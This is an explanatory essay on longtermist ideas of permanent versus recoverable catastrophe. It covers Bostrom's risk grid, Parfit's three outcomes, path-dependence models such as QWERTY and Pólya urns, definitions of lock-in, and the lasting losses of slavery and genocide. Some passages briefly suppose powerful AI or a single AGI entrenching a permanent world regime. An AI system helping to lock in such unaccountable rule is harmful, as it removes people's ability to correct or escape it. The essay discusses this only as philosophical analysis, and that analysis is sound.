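# Lock-in and irreversibility: why some catastrophes are treated as permanent and historical oppressions as temporary

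## The distinction between permanent and recoverable catastrophe

Philosophers who write about the long-term future classify catastrophes by whether humanity as a whole could recover from them. They define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. They consider any disaster short of this recoverable, however many people it kills, because humanity can regain its earlier prospects even if the victims cannot.

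The distinction can look strange when applied to slavery. Atlantic slavery lasted more than three centuries and ruined millions of lives, and slavery in general is far older. The philosopher William MacAskill writes in his notes to *What We Owe the Future* that it probably became widespread only with the settled societies that followed the agricultural revolution, thousands of years ago. Yet slavery was recoverable by the usual criteria, while a world tyranny, which has never existed, is a stock example of a permanent catastrophe.

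Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who supplied much of the field's terminology, told the journalist Ross Andersen (2012) that new technology might make it much easier for a regime to watch its population and weed out dissidents. He said the result could be a "permanently stable tyranny", whereas past tyrannies all eventually fell. The difference he described was permanence, and he did not claim that the future tyranny would be crueller than a sugar plantation.

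### Longtermism and Parfit's three outcomes

Longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, underlies this distinction. Our species is about 200,000 years old, and the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice* (2020) that the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more, long enough for millions of generations. If future people matter as much as people alive now, then most of what anyone today could protect or spoil lies in the future. Ord came to the subject from work on global poverty and sees a similarity between the two, because future people may be even less able than today's dispossessed to defend themselves against risks that others impose on them.

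Derek Parfit (1984) gave this idea its classic form in the last pages of *Reasons and Persons*. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nobody disputes that each outcome is worse than the one before, but Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He believed most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the 99% war and the 100% war was very much greater.

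His reason was how much history the last 1% would go on to have. Civilisation began a few thousand years ago, and he expected the Earth to remain inhabitable for at least another billion years. He compared that whole possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed (five thousand years out of a billion is a little over four tenths of a second). If 99% of people were killed, the survivors would still have the rest of that history, but killing everyone would end it.

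Parfit thought that two different groups of people would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would, because they think extinction is bad because of all the happiness it prevents. So would people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness but care about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods", meaning the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community. Parfit argued that the highest achievements in all of these probably lie in future centuries. His three outcomes leave out tyranny, but somebody who cares about progress towards a just world has much the same reason to dread a permanent tyranny as to dread extinction, since both would end that progress for good.

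Parfit also assumes, without defending it in those pages, that the survivors of the 99% war rebuild. This is plausible, since one per cent of humanity in 1984 was nearly fifty million people. But if they never got beyond subsistence farming, most of the loss that he assigns to the 100% war would already have happened in the 99% war, and the difference between the two wars would be correspondingly smaller.

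### Bostrom's grid and his four classes

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global), intensity (endurable or terminal) and probability. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm either annihilates its targets or irreversibly cripples them, so that they lose most of their chance of living the life they aspire to. Bostrom counts a lifetime prison sentence as a terminal personal harm, so terminal harm need not involve death. He defines an existential risk as one that is both global and terminal, where the bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

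He revised the grid in 2013 in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He renamed intensity "severity", changed "terminal" to "crushing", and added two levels of scope for harms that span generations. His examples, leaving out harms too small to notice, are as follows.

| Scope | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
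| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Ephemeral global tyranny |
| Trans-generational (numerous generations) | Dark age | Ageing |
| Pan-generational (all or almost all future generations) | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential catastrophe |

Bostrom's table places a global tyranny two rows above the existential corner only because he stipulates that it is "ephemeral." In the 2002 paper, he similarly limits a Nazi-style Reich to one "lasting for a decade," which he considers an extremely horrible event but one that humanity could endure and eventually recover from. He says the same of a world war fought with conventional weapons. If the Reich ruled the whole world permanently, it would be an existential catastrophe by his definition, even if it treated people no differently on any given day.

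Genocide is the clearest case of a harm that is terminal for one group but local for humanity. Bostrom counts it as terminal for the people it destroys, and he mentions that this happened to several American Indian nations. He also names "permanent enslavement" as a local terminal harm, which covers the millions who lived and died as slaves. He does not place Atlantic slavery as a system, and the revised grid has no good cell for it, because the scale of scope combines how many people a harm reaches with how many generations it lasts. Slavery crushed one part of humanity for ten generations or more. Calling it "local" ignores how long it lasted, and calling it "trans-generational" suggests that it crushed everybody. Whichever cell one picks, it does not count as existential, because it ended and because the rest of humanity kept its prospects.

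Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes based on technological maturity, by which he means a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible.

- **Human extinction** means that humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation** means that humanity survives but never gets there. It might collapse and not recover, level off too early, or rise and collapse over and over.
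- **Flawed realisation** means that humanity does reach maturity, in a way that yields only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can put right afterwards. One of his examples is a rich civilisation of machines that have no consciousness, so that nobody is there to enjoy the wealth.
- **Subsequent ruination** means that humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good. Bostrom includes this mainly for completeness, since he thinks people today can do little about it except help humanity to a good start.

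Bostrom treats stagnation, flawed realisation and ruination as comparable in seriousness to extinction. An everlasting tyranny could be stagnation if the rulers froze technology, or flawed realisation if they allowed it to mature under their control. The classification matters because, as Bostrom notes, extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, while flawed realisation and ruination require a judgement about what is valuable, so two people could agree on every fact about a stable future society and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

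The tyranny example is also in tension with Bostrom's view of stagnation. He doubts that humanity could keep collapsing and recovering, or stay on a plateau, indefinitely, because the longer the period, the more likely it is that something breaks the pattern, upwards or downwards. The same reasoning seems to apply to oppressive regimes, so anyone who calls a tyranny permanent has to name something that would stop accidents, revolts and succession crises from eventually bringing it down. In the interview, Bostrom suggested surveillance technology.

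### "Mere ripples"

Bostrom's most notorious remark about past disasters also comes from the 2002 paper, where he explains why people are badly prepared for existential risks. He argues that humans have learned by trial and error to handle dangers such as poisonous foods, hostile tribes, earthquakes, the Black Death, AIDS and two world wars, which gives them no practice with a disaster that can happen only once. He grants that past disasters were tragic for the people immediately affected, but writes that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst of them are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". His reason is that they have not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, and have not determined the long-term fate of the species.

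The papers give very little support for the part about total suffering and happiness. The 2002 paper offers no estimate. The 2013 paper includes a graph of world population over the last century, on which the Spanish flu, the world wars and the Holocaust hardly show, but population does not measure suffering. Bostrom says in the same paper that a dip on such a graph is beside the point, and that existential catastrophes are especially bad because they destroy the future. The argument therefore depends on the claim about the fate of the species. That claim is plainly right if it means that humanity survived and its numbers grew. It is much less obvious that the Second World War left the long-run character of the world's governments unchanged, and population data could not show whether it did.

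Critics have found the passage callous, and *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter in the book *Calamity Theory*, adds that genocide is itself an attempt to remake humanity permanently. Bostrom already accepts in his grid that genocide can be permanent for a people. The dispute is over how much that permanence matters when humanity as a whole survives.

### Ord's definition, and what it asks anyone to know

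In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as one that threatens such destruction. Convergence Analysis, in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, quotes Ord's explanation that he does not intend the word "humanity" to leave out animals, the environment or whatever beings succeed *Homo sapiens*.

Ord sorts these catastrophes by the kind of future humanity gets stuck with: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form". Lock-in, roughly the closing off of most alternative futures, is thus part of his idea of catastrophe. He says new dark ages would be terrible but are not his topic.

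Ord's view of the past also fits this division. In *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from the same book, he writes that many of the harshest injustices are behind us and that persecution has clearly declined over the centuries, though even the most progressive countries have a long way to go. If he is right, people have escaped some very old forms of oppression, but that doesn't show their escape was inevitable.

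In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) tries to define "destruction of potential" more exactly. On one of her main proposals, an event is an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, meaning the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. She measures the full value at stake by what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. She suggests setting the fraction at 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. In her view, a loss of potential, properly understood, amounts to the same thing. A catastrophe can therefore be existential if it makes recovery improbable enough, even if it is not certain to last forever.

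Greaves imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world and uses powerful AI to secure its rule permanently. Only the inner circle knows that it cannot be overthrown. Everyone else organises resistance and keeps hoping, which is rational given their evidence, even though they cannot succeed. She uses the case to argue that the catastrophe occurs at the takeover, whether or not anyone ever discovers that it is permanent. The case also shows that people living under a permanent tyranny might be unable to tell it from a temporary one.

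People could as easily make the opposite mistake and call a recoverable catastrophe permanent. In 1700 slavery had existed for thousands of years and European empires were growing rich on it. An observer using Bostrom's grid might well have classified it as permanent. People who call past oppressions "recoverable" already know how they ended, but those who call a tyranny that does not exist yet "permanent" are making a forecast.

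The factual division depends on whether slavery and conquest ended for reasons that made their end likely or because the world got lucky, and on whether any kind of rule would really escape whatever brought the older kinds down. Even if the facts are as Bostrom and Ord suppose, a moral question remains. Bostrom and other longtermists give the permanent cases far greater weight because so many lives lie in the future. Bostrom counts at least 10<sup>16</sup> if a billion people live at a time for a billion years, even if nobody leaves the Earth. The moral question is whether a number like that should decide how the ruin of an actual people compares with the loss of a possible future, and the grid cannot settle it.

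## What it means for a society to be locked in

Ord writes of a civilisation locked into a terrible form. Economists had already used the term "lock-in" to describe how a market could get stuck with one product even though people were free to choose others. Their most famous example was the layout of the typewriter keyboard, and they never agreed on whether settling on that layout was a mistake. But their models show how early accidents can limit which outcomes are possible much later, and philosophers have since applied the same idea to whole societies.

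### Keyboards and the side of the road

The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, called a sequence of changes path-dependent if events far in the past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on its outcome. His example was the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867 and spent the next six years improving the machine, repeatedly rearranging the keys because the typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics moved the R into the top row so that salesmen could quickly type TYPE WRITER using only that row.

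David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Competitors soon sold typewriters with no typebars to jam. One rival keyboard, the "Ideal", had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. QWERTY still became the standard, and David dates the lock-in to the mid-1890s.

He puts this down to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used the Remington layout from the start. A typist's training was only useful on a matching machine, so every office that bought a QWERTY machine gave the next learner a reason to learn QWERTY, and every new QWERTY typist gave the next office a reason to buy one. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply but typists could not easily retrain, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. Railway gauges have a similar history. The encyclopedia article *Path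 Dependence* notes that a gauge outlasts every piece of equipment that uses it, since new lines nearly always use the same gauge as the lines they connect to.

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. The more drivers keep to one side, the better that side becomes for everyone else, so once one side gets far enough ahead, they all join it. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, because a dog running into the road might have decided it. The winning side need not be the better one.

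In Arthur's formal model, buyers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and each technology improves as more people adopt it. At first the buyers follow their own tastes, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one at random with each purchase. But if A gets so far ahead that its improvements outweigh the tastes of the people who prefer B, they buy A too, and B never sells again. Mathematicians call a threshold like this an absorbing barrier.

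Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, describes a technological path as locked in when ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily change it, though stronger measures might. Swedish drivers were locked into the left side of the road in this sense until 1967, when the government moved the whole country to the right on a single day. No driver could have made that change alone, so whether a country is locked in can depend on who is trying to change it.

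### Was QWERTY a mistake?

David thought the typewriter industry had settled on the wrong system. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented a rival layout in 1932, and David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. The Library of Congress (2023) gives the reported gain as about 74%. There is good reason to be wary of that figure because, as the Library also notes, Dvorak was then a Navy commander and the efficiency expert looking for ways to speed up the Navy's work. In 1956 the federal government announced its own trial, and a few months later it decided to keep QWERTY.

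In *The Fable of the Keys*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. The ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent.

Liebowitz and Margolis made a broader objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, where they accuse economists of treating claims of very different strength as if they were the same. They use the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats to distinguish these claims. If the formats were equally good, VHS won by luck and nobody lost anything. If Beta later proved better for reasons that no buyer could have known, people might regret the choice, but they made no avoidable error. The market failed only if somebody could have known that Beta was better and had a workable way to get it adopted. Liebowitz and Margolis think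 VHS deserved to win because its tapes ran longer. They argue that harmless path dependence is everywhere, and that economists have used it to make avoidable errors look common too.

Liebowitz and Margolis expect avoidable errors to be rare because anyone who spots one can make money by fixing it. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, and everyone chooses A, although B is better once enough people use it. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that an owner of B could subsidise the early adopters and recover the money from later ones. They calculate that with 100 adopters, B's owner could afford to spend up to 2,090 on inducements and A's owner only 1,450.

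Liebowitz and Margolis's reply is a good one for video recorders but much weaker for societies. Nobody can own a future free society and borrow against it to pay for a revolution, many of the people who would gain most are not yet born, and a tyrant can kill anyone who tries to organise the change. Their argument is about voluntary choices. Part of their objection still applies to societies, because a practice can survive as a result of early accidents without being bad. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) describes path dependence as a property of contingent, non-reversible processes, whether or not the outcome is a mistake. Anyone who calls a lock-in a catastrophe therefore needs a separate argument that the locked-in state is bad.

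### An urn with two colours

David compares the typists' choices to draws from a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Each draw takes out a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, and the draws continue forever.

The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is, the urn has two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3, and the chance of two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues in a row also have a chance of 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. So after two draws, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls out of four. The pattern continues, and after 100 draws every number of red balls from 1 to 101 is equally likely.

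As the urn fills up, each new ball matters less and the red share settles down. Before the first draw, the value at which it will settle is uniform between 0 and 1, meaning that no part of the range is more likely than any other part of the same width. For an urn that currently holds *r* red and *b* blue balls, the long-run red share has

mean = *r* / (*r* + *b*)

variance = *rb* / [(*r* + *b*)² (*r* + *b* + 1)]

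where the variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. At the start *r* and *b* are both 1, so the mean is 1/2 and the variance is 1/12. After a first red draw the mean rises to 2/3 and the variance falls by a third, to 1/18. Early chance has narrowed the outcome without fixing it, since any share is still possible and red still ends up in the minority one time in four. If the first ten draws are all red, the mean is 11/12 and red ends up in the minority about one time in 2,000.

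The range of likely outcomes can also narrow without shifting in either direction. If the first hundred draws are fifty red and fifty blue, the mean is still 1/2, but the variance has fallen by 97%. Although nothing dramatic has happened, almost all the extreme futures have become very unlikely.

The feedback in David's account of QWERTY is stronger than in this simple urn. He relies on a theorem by Arthur and two colleagues that, under unbounded increasing returns, one colour's share approaches 100% with probability one. If, for example, the odds of adding a red ball depend on the square of each colour's count, they are 4 to 1 after one red draw rather than 2 to 1, and 16 to 1 after three red draws rather than 4 to 1. Eventually, every new ball is the same colour. A society's values might behave like either urn. They could settle into a lasting mixture whose proportions depend on early luck,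 or one set could drive out all the rest.

### Definitions of lock-in

Ord uses "lock-in" for a situation in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". This is close to the everyday meaning, but it leaves unclear who would find the change impossible. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reject the definition for that reason in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They mention beings created to dislike certain changes. Such a being might have the power to make a change and still be certain never to make it, so it is hard to say whether the change is possible.

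Riedel's earlier *Value lock-in notes* (2021) uses a narrower definition, based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Under this definition, values are locked in if an AGI with stable values is the single highest authority in the world, and the lock-in is global if it covers all life that originates on Earth. The definition specifies who holds power but leaves out every other way a society could become locked in.

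Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call an important feature of the long-term future locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out, and if far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial chance afterwards. They judge uncertainty from the standpoint of an imagined, extremely well-informed observer, not of people living at the time. This observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours and treats only things like the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. The hopeful rebels in Greaves's dictatorship could therefore be living under a lock-in without knowing it.

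Their definition of global value lock-in has the same structure. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. A lock-in that eventually ends, for example through contact with an alien civilisation, also counts if it lasts at least millions of years and makes a large difference to how good the future is.

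The definition has no exact threshold. One red ball probably isn't enough for a lock-in, since every long-run share is still possible, but ten in a row probably are. Some writers set a lower bar by considering only how long something lasts. In *Here Are The Pathways*, the founder of Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, uses the term for a feature of the world that stays stable for centuries or longer. By that standard, slavery was locked in for thousands of years and then abolished, so this usage cannot separate permanent catastrophes from recoverable ones.

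MacAskill thinks the joint definition is the best available but would rather drop the term "lock-in". In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he argues that the term suggests a state nobody can escape, whereas some of the cases that worry him most involve powerful people who could change things but won't. Redefining it as a state that persists doesn't work well either, because society might change a great deal and still be on a course that one early event largely determined. His example is whether the United States or China becomes dominant after the arrival of aligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans that reliably does what its makers intend). Either country's government might later change beyond recognition, but which one became dominant could still affect how well things go in the very long run.

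His replacement, "persistent path-dependence", covers effects that meet all of these conditions:

- They could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently.
- They can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that is long.
- They change how good one should expect the future to be, even the very distant future.

QWERTY would fail the last condition even if people used it for a million years, but the US Constitution might meet all of them. MacAskill notes that its liberal values have survived for over 250 years in a modified but recognisable form, and he thinks they could shape institutions that last vastly longer. If so, the founders will have had a persistent effect even though the country was never locked in during their lifetimes. He also accepts that path dependence comes in degrees. He estimates that this century will remove about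 a third of the variance in the future's value, which is the same proportion that a single draw from the two-ball urn removes.

### Four test cases

The definitions disagree about some fairly simple cases.

| Case | Ord | Riedel | Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A world ruler who could change course but never will | Not for the ruler, though it is for the subjects | Only if the ruler is an AGI | Yes | Yes |
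| An endless cycle of boom and bust | The cycle is, the level of wealth is not | No | The cycle is | If the cycle was avoidable and matters |
| A society that has reflected for a long time and is unlikely to change its mind | No | Only under a single AGI | If its conclusions were uncertain beforehand | If it could easily have concluded otherwise |
| Human extinction | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The hardest case for Ord is a dictator who will live for millions of years and could free everyone tomorrow with one order, while nobody else has any way to change the society. Ord could reply that only the subjects' abilities matter, but then many ordinary dictatorships would also count as locked in, because a Soviet citizen in 1950 had no means of changing the system either. The joint definition avoids this problem because it depends only on how likely the dictator is to give the order.

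Whether a society counts as locked in depends on which of its features is considered. A well-informed observer might be certain that a civilisation will never leave a cycle of boom and bust, but have no idea whether it will be rich or poor in a given century. On the joint definition, the cycle is locked in but the level of wealth is not, and someone still has to decide which matters. Bostrom chose the cycle when he classed endless collapse and recovery as permanent stagnation.

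The joint definition works least well for a reflective society. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that they cannot distinguish a thoughtful society that is still open to argument from one that rashly committed to its first guess. Ord can, because people who are free to revise their views can also change their future. But a reflective society isn't necessarily free of its past. If every civilisation that thinks for long enough reaches the same conclusions, the observer was never in much doubt about what they would be, and was mainly uncertain whether this civilisation would get the chance to think. If the conclusions depend on where a society started, the values of whoever first held power may still be shaping it, however careful the reflection was.

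MacAskill uses extinction as his benchmark for persistence, but on Riedel's definition it isn't a lock-in, because nobody is left to hold any values. On the other definitions, extinction locks in the absence of humans, though the Earth could have a civilisation again if another intelligent species evolved.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill had offered a framework in *What We Owe the Future* for measuring how much a lasting state of affairs matters, which none of these definitions does. The significance of a state is how much better or worse it makes the world, on average, while it lasts. Its persistence is how long it lasts. Its contingency is how much it depends on a particular action or event, which can be roughly estimated as the share of those years in which the world would otherwise have been in some other state. Multiplying the three gives the long-run value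 of the action.

If Atlantic slavery did one unit of harm in an average year, it did 350 units over its roughly 350 years, leaving aside any effects that outlasted it. A world tyranny that did a tenth as much harm per year but lasted a million years would do 100,000 units, nearly 300 times as much, entirely because it lasted longer. These numbers are invented, but they show how a longtermist can rank a milder regime as a far greater disaster than slavery without thinking that slavery was mild.

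The comparison is complicated by the possibility that slavery's end depended on the abolitionists. If Atlantic slavery would have collapsed fifty years later without them, for economic reasons, then by this arithmetic they prevented 50 units of harm. If it would have lasted as long as the imaginary tyranny, they prevented about a million. The figure of 350 years already includes the effect of whatever the abolitionists achieved, so it cannot be used to argue that slavery was bound to be temporary.

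## Losses that are irreversible for a person, a people or humanity

MacAskill's calculation includes the harm of Atlantic slavery only up to the year slavery ended. But emancipation in the United States, which freed about four million people, came too late for everyone who had already died in slavery. A temporary institution can cause permanent losses, so anyone who calls a catastrophe recoverable has to say who recovers and what they get back.

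### Two meanings of "irreversible"

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that any act or loss is irreversible if described narrowly enough, because time runs only one way. A government can tear up a road it built in May, but it can't put the land to another use in that same May. Permanence alone doesn't make a loss serious. For example, nobody takes special precautions to protect wisdom teeth. In many cases the question is how much it would cost to put things back. Forests can regrow and developers can restore land, sometimes at enormous expense.

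Sunstein thinks people who worry about irreversible harm usually have one of two more specific ideas in mind. One comes from economics. If people keep an ancient redwood forest, they can still cut it down later, but once loggers clear it, nobody can decide to keep it after learning more about its value. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra value of keeping such choices open while people learn more.

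The other idea, from environmental ethics, concerns things that nothing else can replace. Someone who mourns the extinction of tigers would not feel repaid by any sum of money. Sunstein calls such goods incommensurable with money, meaning that they are not interchangeable with the price people pay for them. He doesn't claim that their value is infinite, since people limit what they spend even on protecting their own children. An artificial watercourse might carry the same water as a wild river and still be no substitute, because people valued the river partly for its origins and history.

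Longtermists mostly use lost flexibility to distinguish permanent catastrophes from recoverable ones. Bostrom and Ord use "potential" to mean roughly the range of good futures that humanity can still reach, and for them a permanent tyranny is terrible because it puts most of those futures out of reach. The destruction of a people is irreversible in a different sense, because that people cannot be brought back, even if the rest of humanity has exactly as many choices as before.

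Lawyers also speak of irreparable harm. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2017), Sunstein explains that a loss can be irreparable because nothing can restore the earlier state, or because the available remedies are not enough. He adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy is enough. American judges consider irreparable harm when they decide whether to halt a project before trial. The Supreme Court observed in 1987 that money can seldom make up for environmental damage, but it refused to let judges presume irreparable harm in every environmental case, since halting a project can do lasting damage too. For example, if a judge blocks a logging road, foresters may be unable to remove diseased trees before the infection spreads.

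A delay can look reversible to the people who impose it but be irreversible for those who live under it. Pennsylvania's gradual abolition act of 1780 freed nobody who was already enslaved. It covered only children born afterwards to enslaved mothers, and they had to serve until they were 28. The legislators could always pass a faster law in a later year, but it would come too late for a man who died enslaved in 1790 at the age of fifty.

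### When the oppression stops and the loss remains

Death is the simplest case, because nobody can give a dead person anything back. The losses of enslavement are partly reversible. A freed woman regains control of her own life, and in principle someone could pay her the wages she should have earned, but nobody can return the years. After the American Civil War, freed people placed newspaper advertisements looking for relatives whom slaveholders had sold away decades earlier. Some found them, but a mother who found her grown son had still missed his childhood.

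Whether a people can recover a language depends largely on what its speakers left behind. A government can decide in a single day to stop punishing children for speaking their parents' language, but the last fluent speaker may already be dead. For well over a thousand years, hardly anyone spoke Hebrew as a mother tongue. Jews were able to revive it in the late nineteenth century because they had an enormous body of Hebrew writing and had never stopped praying and studying in the language. If the last speaker of an unwritten language dies before anyone records it, her descendants have nothing from which to relearn it.

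The Cathars were a Christian movement in medieval southern France and northern Italy who taught that an evil power had made the material world. Their preachers, known as the perfect, refused to kill, swear oaths or eat meat, and women could join them. Pope Innocent III called a crusade that reached Languedoc in 1209 and began twenty years of war. Inquisitors then hunted the survivors for most of a century, and in 1321 the last known Cathar preacher of Languedoc was burned at the stake.

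By the Cathars' own rules, nobody can restart their church, because only someone who had received their central rite could give it to others, by the laying on of hands, and nobody alive has received it. This is still so even though the persecution ended long ago and France has had freedom of religion since the Revolution, so that anyone there may now profess whatever Cathar doctrine they can reconstruct. Reconstruction is difficult because the Cathars' enemies wrote most of the surviving evidence about them. Some historians doubt that the Cathars of Languedoc had an organised church at all before the crusade, and the inquisitors may have destroyed the evidence that would settle the question.

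The extinction of a species is a permanent loss for humanity, since no later human will see the animal alive. Yet hardly anyone would say that losing one species of frog destroys most of humanity's potential. Bostrom's grid allows for such cases, since he lists the destruction of cultural heritage as endurable even though it affects all future generations.

### Social death

In *Slavery and Social Death*, the sociologist Orlando Patterson (1982) defines slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". By "permanent" he means that slavery normally lasted for the slave's whole life, and he makes no claim about how long the institution lasts. Virginia's assembly wrote this permanence into law in 1661. White indentured servants who ran away had to make up the missing time by serving longer, but the act described Black runaways as incapable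 of doing so, since a person already serving for life had no time to add.

"Natal alienation" is Patterson's term for the loss of every recognised tie of birth, to parents and ancestors as well as to children and their descendants. He uses it to explain why slavery passed from parent to child. Slaves had no recognised claims of birth to pass on, and nobody else had a recognised claim on their children, so the master could take them. The master's total power over a slave's lifetime isn't enough to explain this, because in many societies debt bondage was also lifelong in practice and creditors could sell their debtors, yet the debtors' children almost never inherited the status.

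Patterson acknowledges that slaves had strong ties to family and friends, but no master had to respect those ties. Isaiah Butler, who had been a slave in South Carolina, recalled that every slave understood a master's threat to "put you in my pocket" as a threat to sell them. Patterson uses the term "social death" for this condition, in which a slave officially belonged to no community except through the master.

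Enslaved people also lost much of their connection to those who came before them. Patterson writes that "a past is not a heritage", because masters did not let slaves freely draw on their ancestors' experience to understand their own lives. He cites a study by the historian Michael Craton, who collected oral history from descendants of the slaves of Worthy Park, a Jamaican plantation, and found that their family memories went back remarkably few generations. Although they had been free for well over a century, they could not recover memories that nobody had been able to hand down.

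*Social Death and Rastafari Reason* criticizes Patterson's concept of social death. It argues that he failed to take the reasoning of the Rastafari movement seriously, and that viewing his concerns through that reasoning reveals problems with using the concept in Black studies. Rastafari began in 1930s Jamaica among descendants of slaves who looked to Africa, and especially Ethiopia, for their heritage. The movement shows that people can build a living tradition after natal alienation, even though they cannot simply resume the traditions their own ancestors lost.

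In *Genocide and Social Death*, the philosopher Claudia Card (2003) uses Patterson's idea of social death to explain what distinguishes genocide from other mass murder. She argues that genocide destroys social vitality, which people have when their relationships, with the living and across generations, give them an identity and make their lives meaningful. On her account, a government can commit genocide without killing anyone, for instance by sterilising members of a group or by taking away their children to raise them in another group. She also questions the usual assumption that physical death is a worse harm than social death.

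Card disagrees with a fellow philosopher, Laurence Thomas, about whether the Holocaust natally alienated Jews. Thomas thinks American slavery did this to its victims, whose memories of their original cultures were gone after seven generations, but that the Holocaust did not, because the central traditions of Judaism survived. Card replies that a tradition can survive without every survivor being able to return to it. Christian families hid some Jewish children and raised them as Christians, and some of those children learned where they came from only much later, if ever. Other survivors had lost their whole family and the village where they had practised their religion. Judaism did recover as a religion, as Thomas says, but Card is right that many survivors were natally alienated and that the way of life of the small Jewish towns of eastern Europe did not recover.

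More recent survivors provide some direct evidence for her account. *Social death and the loss of a 'world'* (2017) draws on in-depth interviews with people from Darfur and the Nuba Mountains in Sudan, and finds that social death helps to describe what happened to them. All of them were living in the United States or Britain when interviewed, so it is hard to separate what the violence did to their communities from what exile did.

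### Is genocide an existential catastrophe?

The literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods argue in *Endgame Philosophy* that Bostrom is wrong by his own definition to class genocide as a local harm. People who commit genocide, they say, are trying to remove some ways of being human for good and set up a new one under new rules, which would permanently limit humanity's potential. They cite Hannah Arendt, who described the concentration camps as laboratories for changing human nature. They also argue that everyone is under threat of genocide, since nothing about human beings rules it out.

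The strongest argument that historical oppressions can be permanent is that a people that has been wiped out stays wiped out, even if its killers lose the war. Schuster and Woods quote the Native American activist Winona LaDuke, who writes that more than 2,000 Indigenous nations have gone extinct in the Western Hemisphere. Perpetrators' aims and threats are weaker evidence of permanence. The Nazis wanted to remake humanity but held power for only twelve years, and a standing threat of genocide, like a standing threat of nuclear war, is not yet a catastrophe.

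The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte objects to treating the apocalypse as a future event. In *Climate Change: An Unprecedentedly Old Catastrophe*, Whyte (2019) writes that Indigenous peoples in North America have already been through at least one ecological catastrophe caused by other humans. In the nineteenth century the United States forced some Potawatomi from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains, about 1,000 miles south by his account, where they had to adapt quickly to a completely different ecosystem and climate. In a passage that Schuster and Woods quote, he lists what many non-Indigenous people dread most about climate change, including ecosystem collapse, economic crash and forced relocation, and says that colonialism has already put Indigenous peoples through all of it. He told the podcast For The Wild, in *Kyle Whyte on the Colonial Genesis of Climate Change*, that his people's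 ancestors would have seen today's landscape as a dystopia as extreme as those in many Hollywood films.

Whyte's examples partly support the longtermist view, since they show that a people can survive the collapse of its world. *Our Ancestors' Dystopia Now* (2016) describes Indigenous conservationists who sustain particular plants and animals that have been part of their communities' lives for generations, and who try to learn from those relationships and put them into practice. But Whyte's examples also show how little "recovery" can mean, because the Potawatomi still exist but have lost most of the conditions their ancestors lived under. Readers told that humanity would probably recover from a catastrophe might expect the old world to return, which has not happened for the Potawatomi.

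Longtermists can reply that "recoverable" describes humanity's prospects, not those of the victims. A historian can say that Europe recovered from the Black Death without denying that the deaths were permanent. Longtermists can likewise agree with Card about social death and with Whyte about the Potawatomi, and still point out that humanity went on to have a future with many good possibilities. On this view, Bostrom's "ripples" remark was callous, but his classification was correct.

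### Could a destroyed people have changed the long run?

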